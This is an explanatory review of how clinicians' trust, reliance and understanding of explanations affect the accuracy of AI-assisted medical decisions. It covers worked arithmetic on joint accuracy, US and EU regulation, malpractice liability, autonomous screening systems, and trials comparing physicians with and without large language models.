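# AI advice in clinical decisions: how clinicians' trust and understanding of explanations affect the result

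## What happens when an AI system advises a clinician?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Simple versions follow rules written by people, such as an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact harmfully. Newer versions use models trained on data. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish AI-based support from the older kind. These models read radiographs and electrocardiograms, help sort patients by urgency and suggest prescriptions.

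Most clinical AI systems only advise, so the result for the patient depends on both the model's output and how the clinician interprets and acts on it. A clinician may dismiss correct advice. They may also accept wrong advice, sometimes because it came with a convincing image or written explanation. How often each happens depends partly on the clinician's trust in the system and partly on their task expertise, meaning their training and experience in the specific task the AI assists.

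### One radiograph

A 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough, breathlessness and a slight fever. The doctor orders a chest radiograph and sees a hazy patch low in the right lung. He has a history of heart trouble, and she first suspects fluid from heart failure. Then she scrolls to the next image, where the software has coloured a region over the patch and labelled it "pneumonia, 82%".

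Real products differ a little from this. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and tests as well as the X-ray, so commercial software tends to report a visible sign instead, typically consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). One such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, checks for ten findings, scores each from 0 to 100 and maps its location, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. At the hospital in *Development of a new prognostic model to predict pneumonia outcome*, doctors reach that product's results by scrolling down from the original X-ray, much as the invented doctor does.

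The model's output is "pneumonia", and its confidence score is 82%. The coloured region is an explanation, which means anything that accompanies an output to convey why the model produced it, such as a heat map, a list of factors, similar past cases or written reasoning. Software derives the region from the model's internal calculations, but the region may not reflect what actually determined the output. An explanation is faithful if it does reflect this, and plausible if it convinces the person looking at it. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful.

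The doctor can accept the advice and start antibiotics. She can modify it, agreeing that infection is possible but also treating the heart and ordering a CT scan before she settles on a diagnosis. Or she can reject it and keep her diagnosis of heart failure. The choice is hers, partly for legal reasons.

### What the 82% means

The score can be read as a probability if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the score matches the fraction of cases with that score that have the disease (*Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, 2026). Of every 100 radiographs that score 82, about 82 should then show pneumonia. Image classifiers are not necessarily well calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example in which the raw scores are too close to zero and one, so the model is overconfident. It also notes that a well-calibrated model can lose its calibration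 when conditions change. A move to another hospital is one such change, and Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, warn that unreliable confidence scores could then mislead clinicians.

The same score can mean different things in different products. At the hospital just described, the Lunit software drew its map on the image once a score passed 15. For hChestXR, the system in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, the manufacturer set the threshold for a positive result at 50. A score of 30 would therefore put a mark on the image in Lunit but count as negative in hChestXR.

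Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, describe further difficulties with AI scores. A software update can change what a 3 out of 5 means, perhaps without the radiologist knowing. Two radiologists can interpret the same score differently, and neither may know how scores are distributed among their own hospital's patients. Bernstein and colleagues propose printing two error rates beside each score, both calculated from local records. The first is the share of patients at or above that score who turn out not to have the disease. The second is the share of patients below it who turn out to have it. In their breast-screening example, 98% of women who score 0.2 or higher do not have cancer, while 0.24% of those who score below 0.2, about one in 400, do. They offer the proposal as a hypothesis and describe how to test it.

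### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the clinician's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's advice change or settle the decision. A doctor may therefore accept the advice without trusting the software.

Researchers disagree about how closely trust and reliance are connected. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which uses Lee and See's definition of trust, treats reliance as the behaviour that follows from trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The second view seems closer to how an emergency department works. A doctor with twenty people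 waiting may follow software she doubts, and a doctor who trusts the software may still overrule it when she is confident in her own judgment. If this view is right, researchers cannot measure reliance with a questionnaire about trust and have to record clinicians' decisions instead.

Reliance also can't be detected when the doctor and the software agree. If the doctor in the invented case had thought of pneumonia first, nobody could tell whether she had relied on the software or on her own judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore measures reliance as the probability that the decision-maker picks the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. So the doctor's switch from heart failure to pneumonia counts as reliance.

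If the patient had heart failure, she over-relied on the AI by switching to pneumonia, because its advice was worse than her own judgement. She would have under-relied if he had pneumonia and she had stuck to heart failure. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, is a common cause of over-reliance. For instance, she might stop thinking about the patient's swollen ankles once she sees "pneumonia" on the screen.

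Judging the doctor's reliance on the AI by how the case turned out requires hindsight she did not have. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to this approach and proposes instead that a doctor relies appropriately if she defers to the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than she would. By that standard, a doctor who follows a system with a better record than her own makes a sound choice even when the system is wrong. That seems the fairer way to judge a doctor. The arithmetic below uses hindsight because it counts what happened to patients.

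### Four outcomes and one formula

In the simplest case, a doctor uses AI advice to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The advice may be right or wrong, and she may follow or override it. Her decision is correct if she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the final accuracy by adding the shares of cases in which each happens.

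The same sum can be written with three quantities. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *p* the clinician's final accuracy when it is right, and *q* the clinician's final accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

joint accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

The 82% on the screen is not *a*. That score belongs to one radiograph, while *a* is the system's record over all of them.

If an AI is right in 80% of cases, and the doctor it advises makes the right decision in 95% of those cases and catches the AI's mistake in 40% of the rest, their joint accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76 + 0.08, or 84%. This is four percentage points higher than the AI's accuracy alone. If the doctor would also score below 84% alone, the pair has reached complementarity, which means they do better together than either does alone.

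Now the manufacturer adds an explanation, perhaps a sharper heat map with a fluent sentence underneath, and the advice becomes more persuasive. The doctor overrides right advice less often, so *p* rises to 98%. She also catches fewer mistakes, and *q* falls to 20%. Joint accuracy is now 0.784 + 0.04, or 82.4%. Over 1,000 patients the change looks like this:

| Outcome | Advice alone | Advice with the persuasive explanation |
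|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor follows (correct decision) | 760 | 784 |
| AI right, doctor overrides (wrong decision) | 40 | 16 |
| AI wrong, doctor follows (wrong decision) | 120 | 160 |
| AI wrong, doctor overrides (correct decision) | 80 | 40 |
| Correct decisions in total | 840 | 824 |

With the same model, adding the explanation leads doctors to follow good advice they would have overruled for 24 patients, but also to follow bad advice they would have caught for 40 patients.

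Whether this trade-off improves joint accuracy depends on *a*, the AI's accuracy. The explanation adds 3 points to *p*, which applies when the AI is right, and takes 20 points from *q*, which applies when it is wrong. It helps if *a* × 0.03 is greater than (1 − *a*) × 0.20, which means *a* must be greater than 0.20 ÷ 0.23, or about 87%. At 80%, no gain in *p* could make up for the loss in *q*, because even raising *p* to 100% would only return joint accuracy to 84%, its level without the explanation. At 90%, the explanation raises joint accuracy from 89.5% to 90.2%. The same heat map could therefore improve decisions at the hospital where its makers tested it and worsen them at another where the model is less accurate, even if the doctors behave identically in both. An explanation is safe at every level of AI accuracy only if it raises *p* or *q* without lowering the other.

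*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) charts the trade-off between following right advice and catching wrong advice for an AI that is right 75% of the time. The chart's lines of equal accuracy have a slope of −3 because right advice is three times as common as wrong advice. A gain of one percentage point in following right advice therefore offsets a loss of three points in catching errors. The ratio is four to one for an AI that is right 80% of the time, and nineteen to one at 95%. As models improve, persuading clinicians to follow the advice becomes easier to justify on average, but it doesn't help the patients for whom the advice is wrong.

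### What a single number hides

How often a doctor follows the advice is a poor measure of how well she decides. In the example without the explanation, she follows it in 880 cases out of 1,000. A colleague who also followed it 88% of the time, but overrode it at random because he could not tell good advice from bad, would get 704 of the AI's 800 right cases right and catch 24 of its 200 errors. His joint accuracy would be 72.8%, lower than the 80% he would get by following the AI every time.

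Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much the accuracy of decisions can vary when a person follows a given share of an AI's recommendations. If the AI is right in seven cases out of ten and the person follows seven of its ten recommendations, they can make anywhere from four to ten correct decisions, depending on which ones they follow. The researchers also show that a person who overrides the AI too often cannot beat it, however well they choose their overrides. With a system that is right 80% of the time, anyone who follows it in fewer than 60% of cases will do worse than if they had always followed it.

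Overall accuracy can also mislead, since it may rise only because people follow the AI's advice more often. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately, that is, reporting *p* and *q*.

Even these four combinations of advice and final decision can group different events together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds the person's first judgement, which makes eight combinations. In the table above, a doctor who was already wrong before getting wrong advice falls in the same row as a doctor who gave up the right answer because of the advice. The software harmed only the second doctor's decision in any useful sense. Telling the two cases apart requires recording the doctor's answer before she sees the advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues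 note that many real settings don't include this step. Asking for a first answer may also anchor her to it.

In the formula, *q* can be read as the share of errors the doctor catches only if rejecting a wrong answer leads her to the right one. That is true when there are two possible answers. With a dozen possible diagnoses, she can reject "pneumonia", settle on heart failure and still miss a blood clot in the lung, so *q* will be lower than the share of wrong advice she rejects. The formula also gives every error the same weight. A missed pneumonia can kill, while a needless course of antibiotics usually does less damage, so it makes sense to apply the formula separately to patients with and without the disease.

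Values for *p* and *q* have to come from watching clinicians make decisions. In a vignette study, clinicians judge written or imaged cases instead of treating patients. This can show how changing one feature, such as the heat map, changes their answers. *Surveys in clinical research* cautions that such cases are static, tidied-up summaries and may be less robust evidence than encounters with real patients. A randomised trial in practice randomly assigns patients or clinicians to care with or without the advice. It can show whether the advice changes what clinicians do and what happens to their patients.

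## Why does a clinician, and not the AI, make the final decision?

If an AI is right in 90% of cases and a clinician using its advice is right in 88%, accuracy alone favours letting the AI decide. People who still want the clinician to decide argue that she knows things about the patient that the model lacks, and that models fail on patients unlike those in their training data. They add that patients expect a person to be responsible for the decision, and that the law assigns the decision and much of the blame to the clinician.

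### Missing information and unfamiliar patients

The doctor in the pneumonia case could see her patient's swollen ankles, while the software had only his radiograph. This difference in available information is greater in psychiatry. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that a screening tool's result often needs further assessment to verify it, and one gave the example of a doctor talking to a patient whom a suicide-risk tool has flagged.

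This reason holds only when the clinician has the extra information. A radiologist working through a long list of scans may have little beyond the image and a one-line request, and sometimes she can't see what information the software used. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, warns that AI can make plausible treatment recommendations based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician may be unable to verify the inputs (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

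Patients unlike those in the training data are a better argument for a human check, since a clinician may recognise that a patient is unusual when the software gives no sign of it. But she may also miss it, because a condition that was rare in the training data is probably rare in her own experience too. The argument also seems to support sending her only the unusual cases. The next section covers experiments on whether clinicians improve accuracy.

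### What patients expect

Patients might want a human to decide even if the AI were right more often. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a chain in which patients trust doctors to interpret AI output responsibly and doctors trust the tools. They draw on an account in which trust concerns how the physician behaves rather than any one result, so on that account a good accuracy record could not simply replace the doctor.

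*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two online experiments in Germany on whether it matters to patients how a doctor uses AI. In the first, 489 people read about four eye consultations and imagined themselves as the patient. Depending on the group, the doctor worked without AI, used software that highlighted features in the retinal photographs, or used software that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. On a seven-point scale, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis also made people rate the doctor as less trustworthy and worry more that she would overlook their individual circumstances.

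Many participants said doctors might rely on the software too much. Some wanted the doctor to record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that a wrong suggestion could not bias her. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested this idea. When the doctor looked at the medical information and the AI output together, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting. When she made her own assessment first, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

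The effect on what patients would do is less clear. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment, but in the second it was about half a point lower when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis from the start. The participants were about 25 years old on average and were imagining an illness, so older patients with a real diagnosis might respond differently. The experiments suggest that patients care whether the doctor forms her own judgment, but because a doctor decided in every version, they don't show whether patients would refuse a system that worked alone.

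### The US exemption

American law gives software developers their own reason to leave the decision to a clinician. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. One of its purposes must also be to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she is not meant to "rely primarily" on them.

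The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January. It replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The pneumonia software in the invented case would not qualify for the exemption, because it analyses an image. A program that lists treatment options for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to practice guidelines could qualify. If the same program advised patients directly, it would be a regulated device, so the exemption depends on having a professional between the program and the patient.

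The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what inputs it needs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm. They should describe the data well enough for a professional to judge whether it represents her patients, and report validation results so that she can see where performance varies or remains untested. For each patient, the software should point out problems such as missing data. All of this information should be in plain language and should not overload the reader.

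Unlike a heat map, this mostly concerns evidence about the system in general. The part about the individual patient works best when the software follows explicit rules, because a doctor can check whether the patient meets a guideline's criteria. She can't check a neural network's calculations in the same way, but she can still compare its recommendation with what she knows.

The rule therefore depends on a clinician who can interpret the basis she is given for a recommendation. The FDA assumes in its kidney-failure example that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the recommendations. It adds that some developers may need to run usability tests. But the statutory criterion concerns what the software is *intended* to enable, and a developer could apparently meet it without showing that clinicians catch bad advice.

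Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the FDA's fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data may fall outside the agency's oversight, while one that predicts an event within 24 hours will not. The FDA bases this distinction on automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for that claim, which is weak support for an important boundary, although it is plausible that people check less when they are rushed.

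### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act treats much of the AI used in diagnosis and treatment as high-risk. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. They must also design the systems so that the person overseeing them can understand what they can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

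The US exemption assumes that the clinician is competent, whereas the AI Act makes the hospital partly responsible for the clinician's competence. The Act does not, however, require a clinician to make every decision. The oversight it requires depends on the system's risk, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until August 2028, European hospitals can buy diagnostic AI that has passed medical device rules but does not have to meet the Act's requirements on human oversight.

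### Who answers for a mistake

While AI is still unevenly adopted, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows wrong AI advice, and for disregarding available information if she rejects correct advice, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

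Leaving the decision to a doctor can also protect the software's developer. Bettelheim reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Because there are few precedents to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the AI had found the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% did in a lung cancer case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In both cases, fewer participants sided with the patient when the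 AI had also missed the abnormality. Fewer also ruled against the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate, presumably because they could then see that radiologists have good reason to dismiss some of its alerts.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied treatment decisions instead of missed findings. Their analysis covered 1,202 American lay people, 1,358 German lay people and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American malpractice cases usually go to lay juries. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected that advice. Participants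 then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| Average rating | Standard dose advised, doctor accepts | Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | Non-standard dose advised, doctor accepts | Non-standard dose advised, doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lay people | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |
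| German lay people | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it, but a doctor who rejects the standard dose also departs from standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the AI's influence more clearly. Among Americans, a doctor who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. American participants therefore rated doctors about 0.4 points lower for disagreeing with the AI, whichever dose the doctors gave.

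When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. The researchers conclude that doctors keep their discretion in such cases. This conclusion is less certain for the German physicians, because the data are compatible with a difference of up to two-thirds of a point in favour of accepting. The study used only one cancer case, in which the patient was always harmed, and collected responses in 2023 and 2024.

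Neither study observed doctors at work, but the risk of a lawsuit could discourage them from overriding AI advice even where the law allows it. Suppose software flags a faint spot that a radiologist takes for a blood vessel. If she orders an unnecessary follow-up scan, the patient suffers some inconvenience and worry. If she dismisses the alert and the spot is cancer, a jury may learn that the software found it. Michael Bernstein, the Brown study's lead author, worries that doctors will order more scans and tests to protect themselves. Fear of a lawsuit would raise *p* and lower *q* when the AI reports a finding, much as the persuasive heat map did.

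The AMA wants to change who is liable when clinical AI harms patients. Its October framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November it called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA is lobbying for its own profession, though it has a point about hospitals that require doctors to use a particular product. But such laws would mainly help doctors who followed wrong advice. Doctors who rejected correct advice might be as exposed to liability as before, so the legal advantage of following the software could grow. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes the more modest recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Doctors who overrode the AI would then at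 least have a written reason to show a court.

### Systems that act alone

Regulators have allowed some AI systems to work without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

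ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports chest radiographs on its own when it finds no abnormality and leaves the others to a radiologist.

Both systems answer a narrow question and refer patients who may need treatment to a clinician. The regulators accepted that some patients would be wrongly cleared without a clinician having a chance to catch the error. IDx-DR's maker also carries malpractice insurance for the system, which shows that liability can shift to the maker when the system makes the decision. Regulators can therefore decide separately for each task whether to keep AI in an advisory role.

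### Can a clinician oversee advice she cannot judge?

Like the colleague in the earlier example who overrode advice at random, a clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad cannot improve on an AI that is usually right. Her approval does not help the patient, but it gives a court someone to blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator has control. On this view, it would be more honest to test the software as an autonomous system and hold its maker responsible.

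One reply is that a doctor can judge advice without understanding the model behind it. The philosopher Alex London, whose position Mattioli and Pelillo discuss, argues that medicine often works well with treatments that have proved effective even though nobody fully understands why they work, so he would put accuracy ahead of explanations. On this view, following a well-tested system is similar to prescribing a well-tested drug. His critics, including Christian Herzog, answer that justified trust requires transparency and accountability as well as accuracy.

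London's argument gives a doctor good reason to use an accurate system, but it doesn't help her decide when to overrule it. She needs her own evidence for that. The doctor in the pneumonia case can examine her patient's ankles, order a CT scan or see whether he improves on antibiotics, all without knowing how the network works. She can oversee the system to the extent that she has such evidence and the time to use it. An explanation might also help, though it may not in practice.

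This reply is much weaker when the software detects something the doctor cannot. One of the consultations in Schaffernak's experiments involved oculomics, the use of eye images to assess a person's general health. If software estimates someone's risk of heart disease from a retinal photograph, an ophthalmologist can check that the photograph is sharp and ask how the system performed in trials. But she cannot see the risk in the image herself, so she has little basis for disagreeing with the estimate.

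## Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

When researchers report that AI improved medical decisions, they usually mean that clinicians did better with it than without it. Many experiments show this improvement, but far fewer show complementarity, where clinicians with AI also do better than the AI alone. Researchers can look for complementarity only if they also test the AI by itself.

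A clinician can improve her decisions simply by following a more accurate AI every time, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out. But then the AI could have made the same decisions without her, and the only remaining reasons to involve her are legal and ethical.

### Conditions for complementarity

Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right, while an AI gets 80 right. If she is also wrong on all 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, she can't correct any of its errors, and the pair can't score above 80. If they share only five errors, at least one of them is right on 95 questions. They then disagree on 35 questions, with the AI right on 20 and the doctor on 15. To beat the AI, she has to pick the right answer on at least 21 of those 35, whereas tossing a coin would get her 17 or 18 on average.

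A doctor with AI can do better than either alone only if the two make mistakes on different cases and the doctor can tell which of them is right when they disagree. Doctors and AI do seem to make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which they did so on written cases. The most reliable decisions in that study combined several people with several AI models.

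Knowing when to trust an AI is hard. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people did two tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its advice. At classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests that the results differed because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

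### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro's team searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which gave 370 comparisons. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and a person nearly always made the final decision.

Results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone (0.07 to 0.39 lower). The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

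Results varied so much between experiments that these averages can't predict what will happen in a particular hospital. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the same 74 papers and argues that the conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments neglected human learning. A clinician who uses one system for months might learn where it fails, but only if she finds out how her cases turned out, which radiologists often don't.

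Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies from health care alone. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, using a pipeline of AI agents to find papers and extract their results. It includes 420 peer-reviewed papers with experiments comparing people alone with people using generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of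 the pipeline, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the pattern matches the one they found by hand in the 2024 analysis.

In both analyses, the comparison between people with AI and people alone showed signs of bias towards small studies with favourable results, so the benefit to people may be smaller than it looks. The 2024 analysis found no such signs when comparing people with AI to the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

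### Doctors with GPT-4

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 in specialist training. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

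Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm (*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*). GPT-4 alone outscored both groups by 16 points (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*).

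That gap comes partly from differences in prompting, not only from doctors ignoring good advice. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4 and included a worked example, while the physicians received no training in how to prompt it. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also exploratory. Still, the trial shows that doctors can gain little from access to a model that outperforms them.

Other trials of GPT-4 did find improvement. When 92 physicians made treatment and management decisions about five written cases, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four questions, and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. Accuracy rose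 from 47% to 65% for those shown a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% for those shown a Black female patient. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

### Trials with stronger models

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Bentegeac and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a trial of 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, who diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Clinicians without AI listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. Their final top three included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

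The clinicians in the AI group fell short of GPT-5 because they often relied on it too little. In 178 cases, a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the clinician corrected the answer in only 85 of them. Over-reliance seemed rare, since a wrong suggestion led clinicians to abandon only one of the 69 answers they had right at first. This may understate over-reliance, because the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right and so could not have misled them. Unlike the comparison group in Goh's trial, this one had no other reference sources, which probably made GPT-5 look more useful.

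*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tested 101 American generalist physicians on cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Each physician wrote management plans for two cases without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The scoring penalised harmful actions and omissions, and weighted severe ones more heavily. Physicians did better when they could use AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 had fewer than two exchanges with it per case on average, and often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

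The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4 as they had used it. That suggests complementarity is possible, though a well-prompted model might be harder to beat. Complementarity also depends on the task. A management plan can contain many actions, and most of the severe errors that AI systems made in this study were omissions, so merging two lists helps even if nobody can tell which is better. But when a doctor is choosing between pneumonia and heart failure, and the AI disagrees, the doctor has to decide which diagnosis is right.

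In a trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, two redesigned workflows raised doctors' accuracy from 75% to 82% and 85%, but the AI alone scored 90%. None of these trials found that doctors using a language model did better than the model alone.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which reviews 140 studies, finds that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients. One exception is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients, in which giving clinicians a language model did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

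### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

These trials show that clinicians use advice badly, but they don't show much about how. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest radiographs. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that uses only the image. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference answers.

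The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Some of that information came from the patient's history, which reduced the radiologists' average error by 4% when they saw it.

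Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not significantly reduce their average error. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident. These effects roughly cancelled out.

A person who combined the two sources correctly would not lose accuracy on average by seeing more information. To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their estimates. In simplified form:

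log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

If radiologists reasoned correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, and they would count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own information. In the best-fitting version, *d* was close to 1 and *b* was lower, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image.

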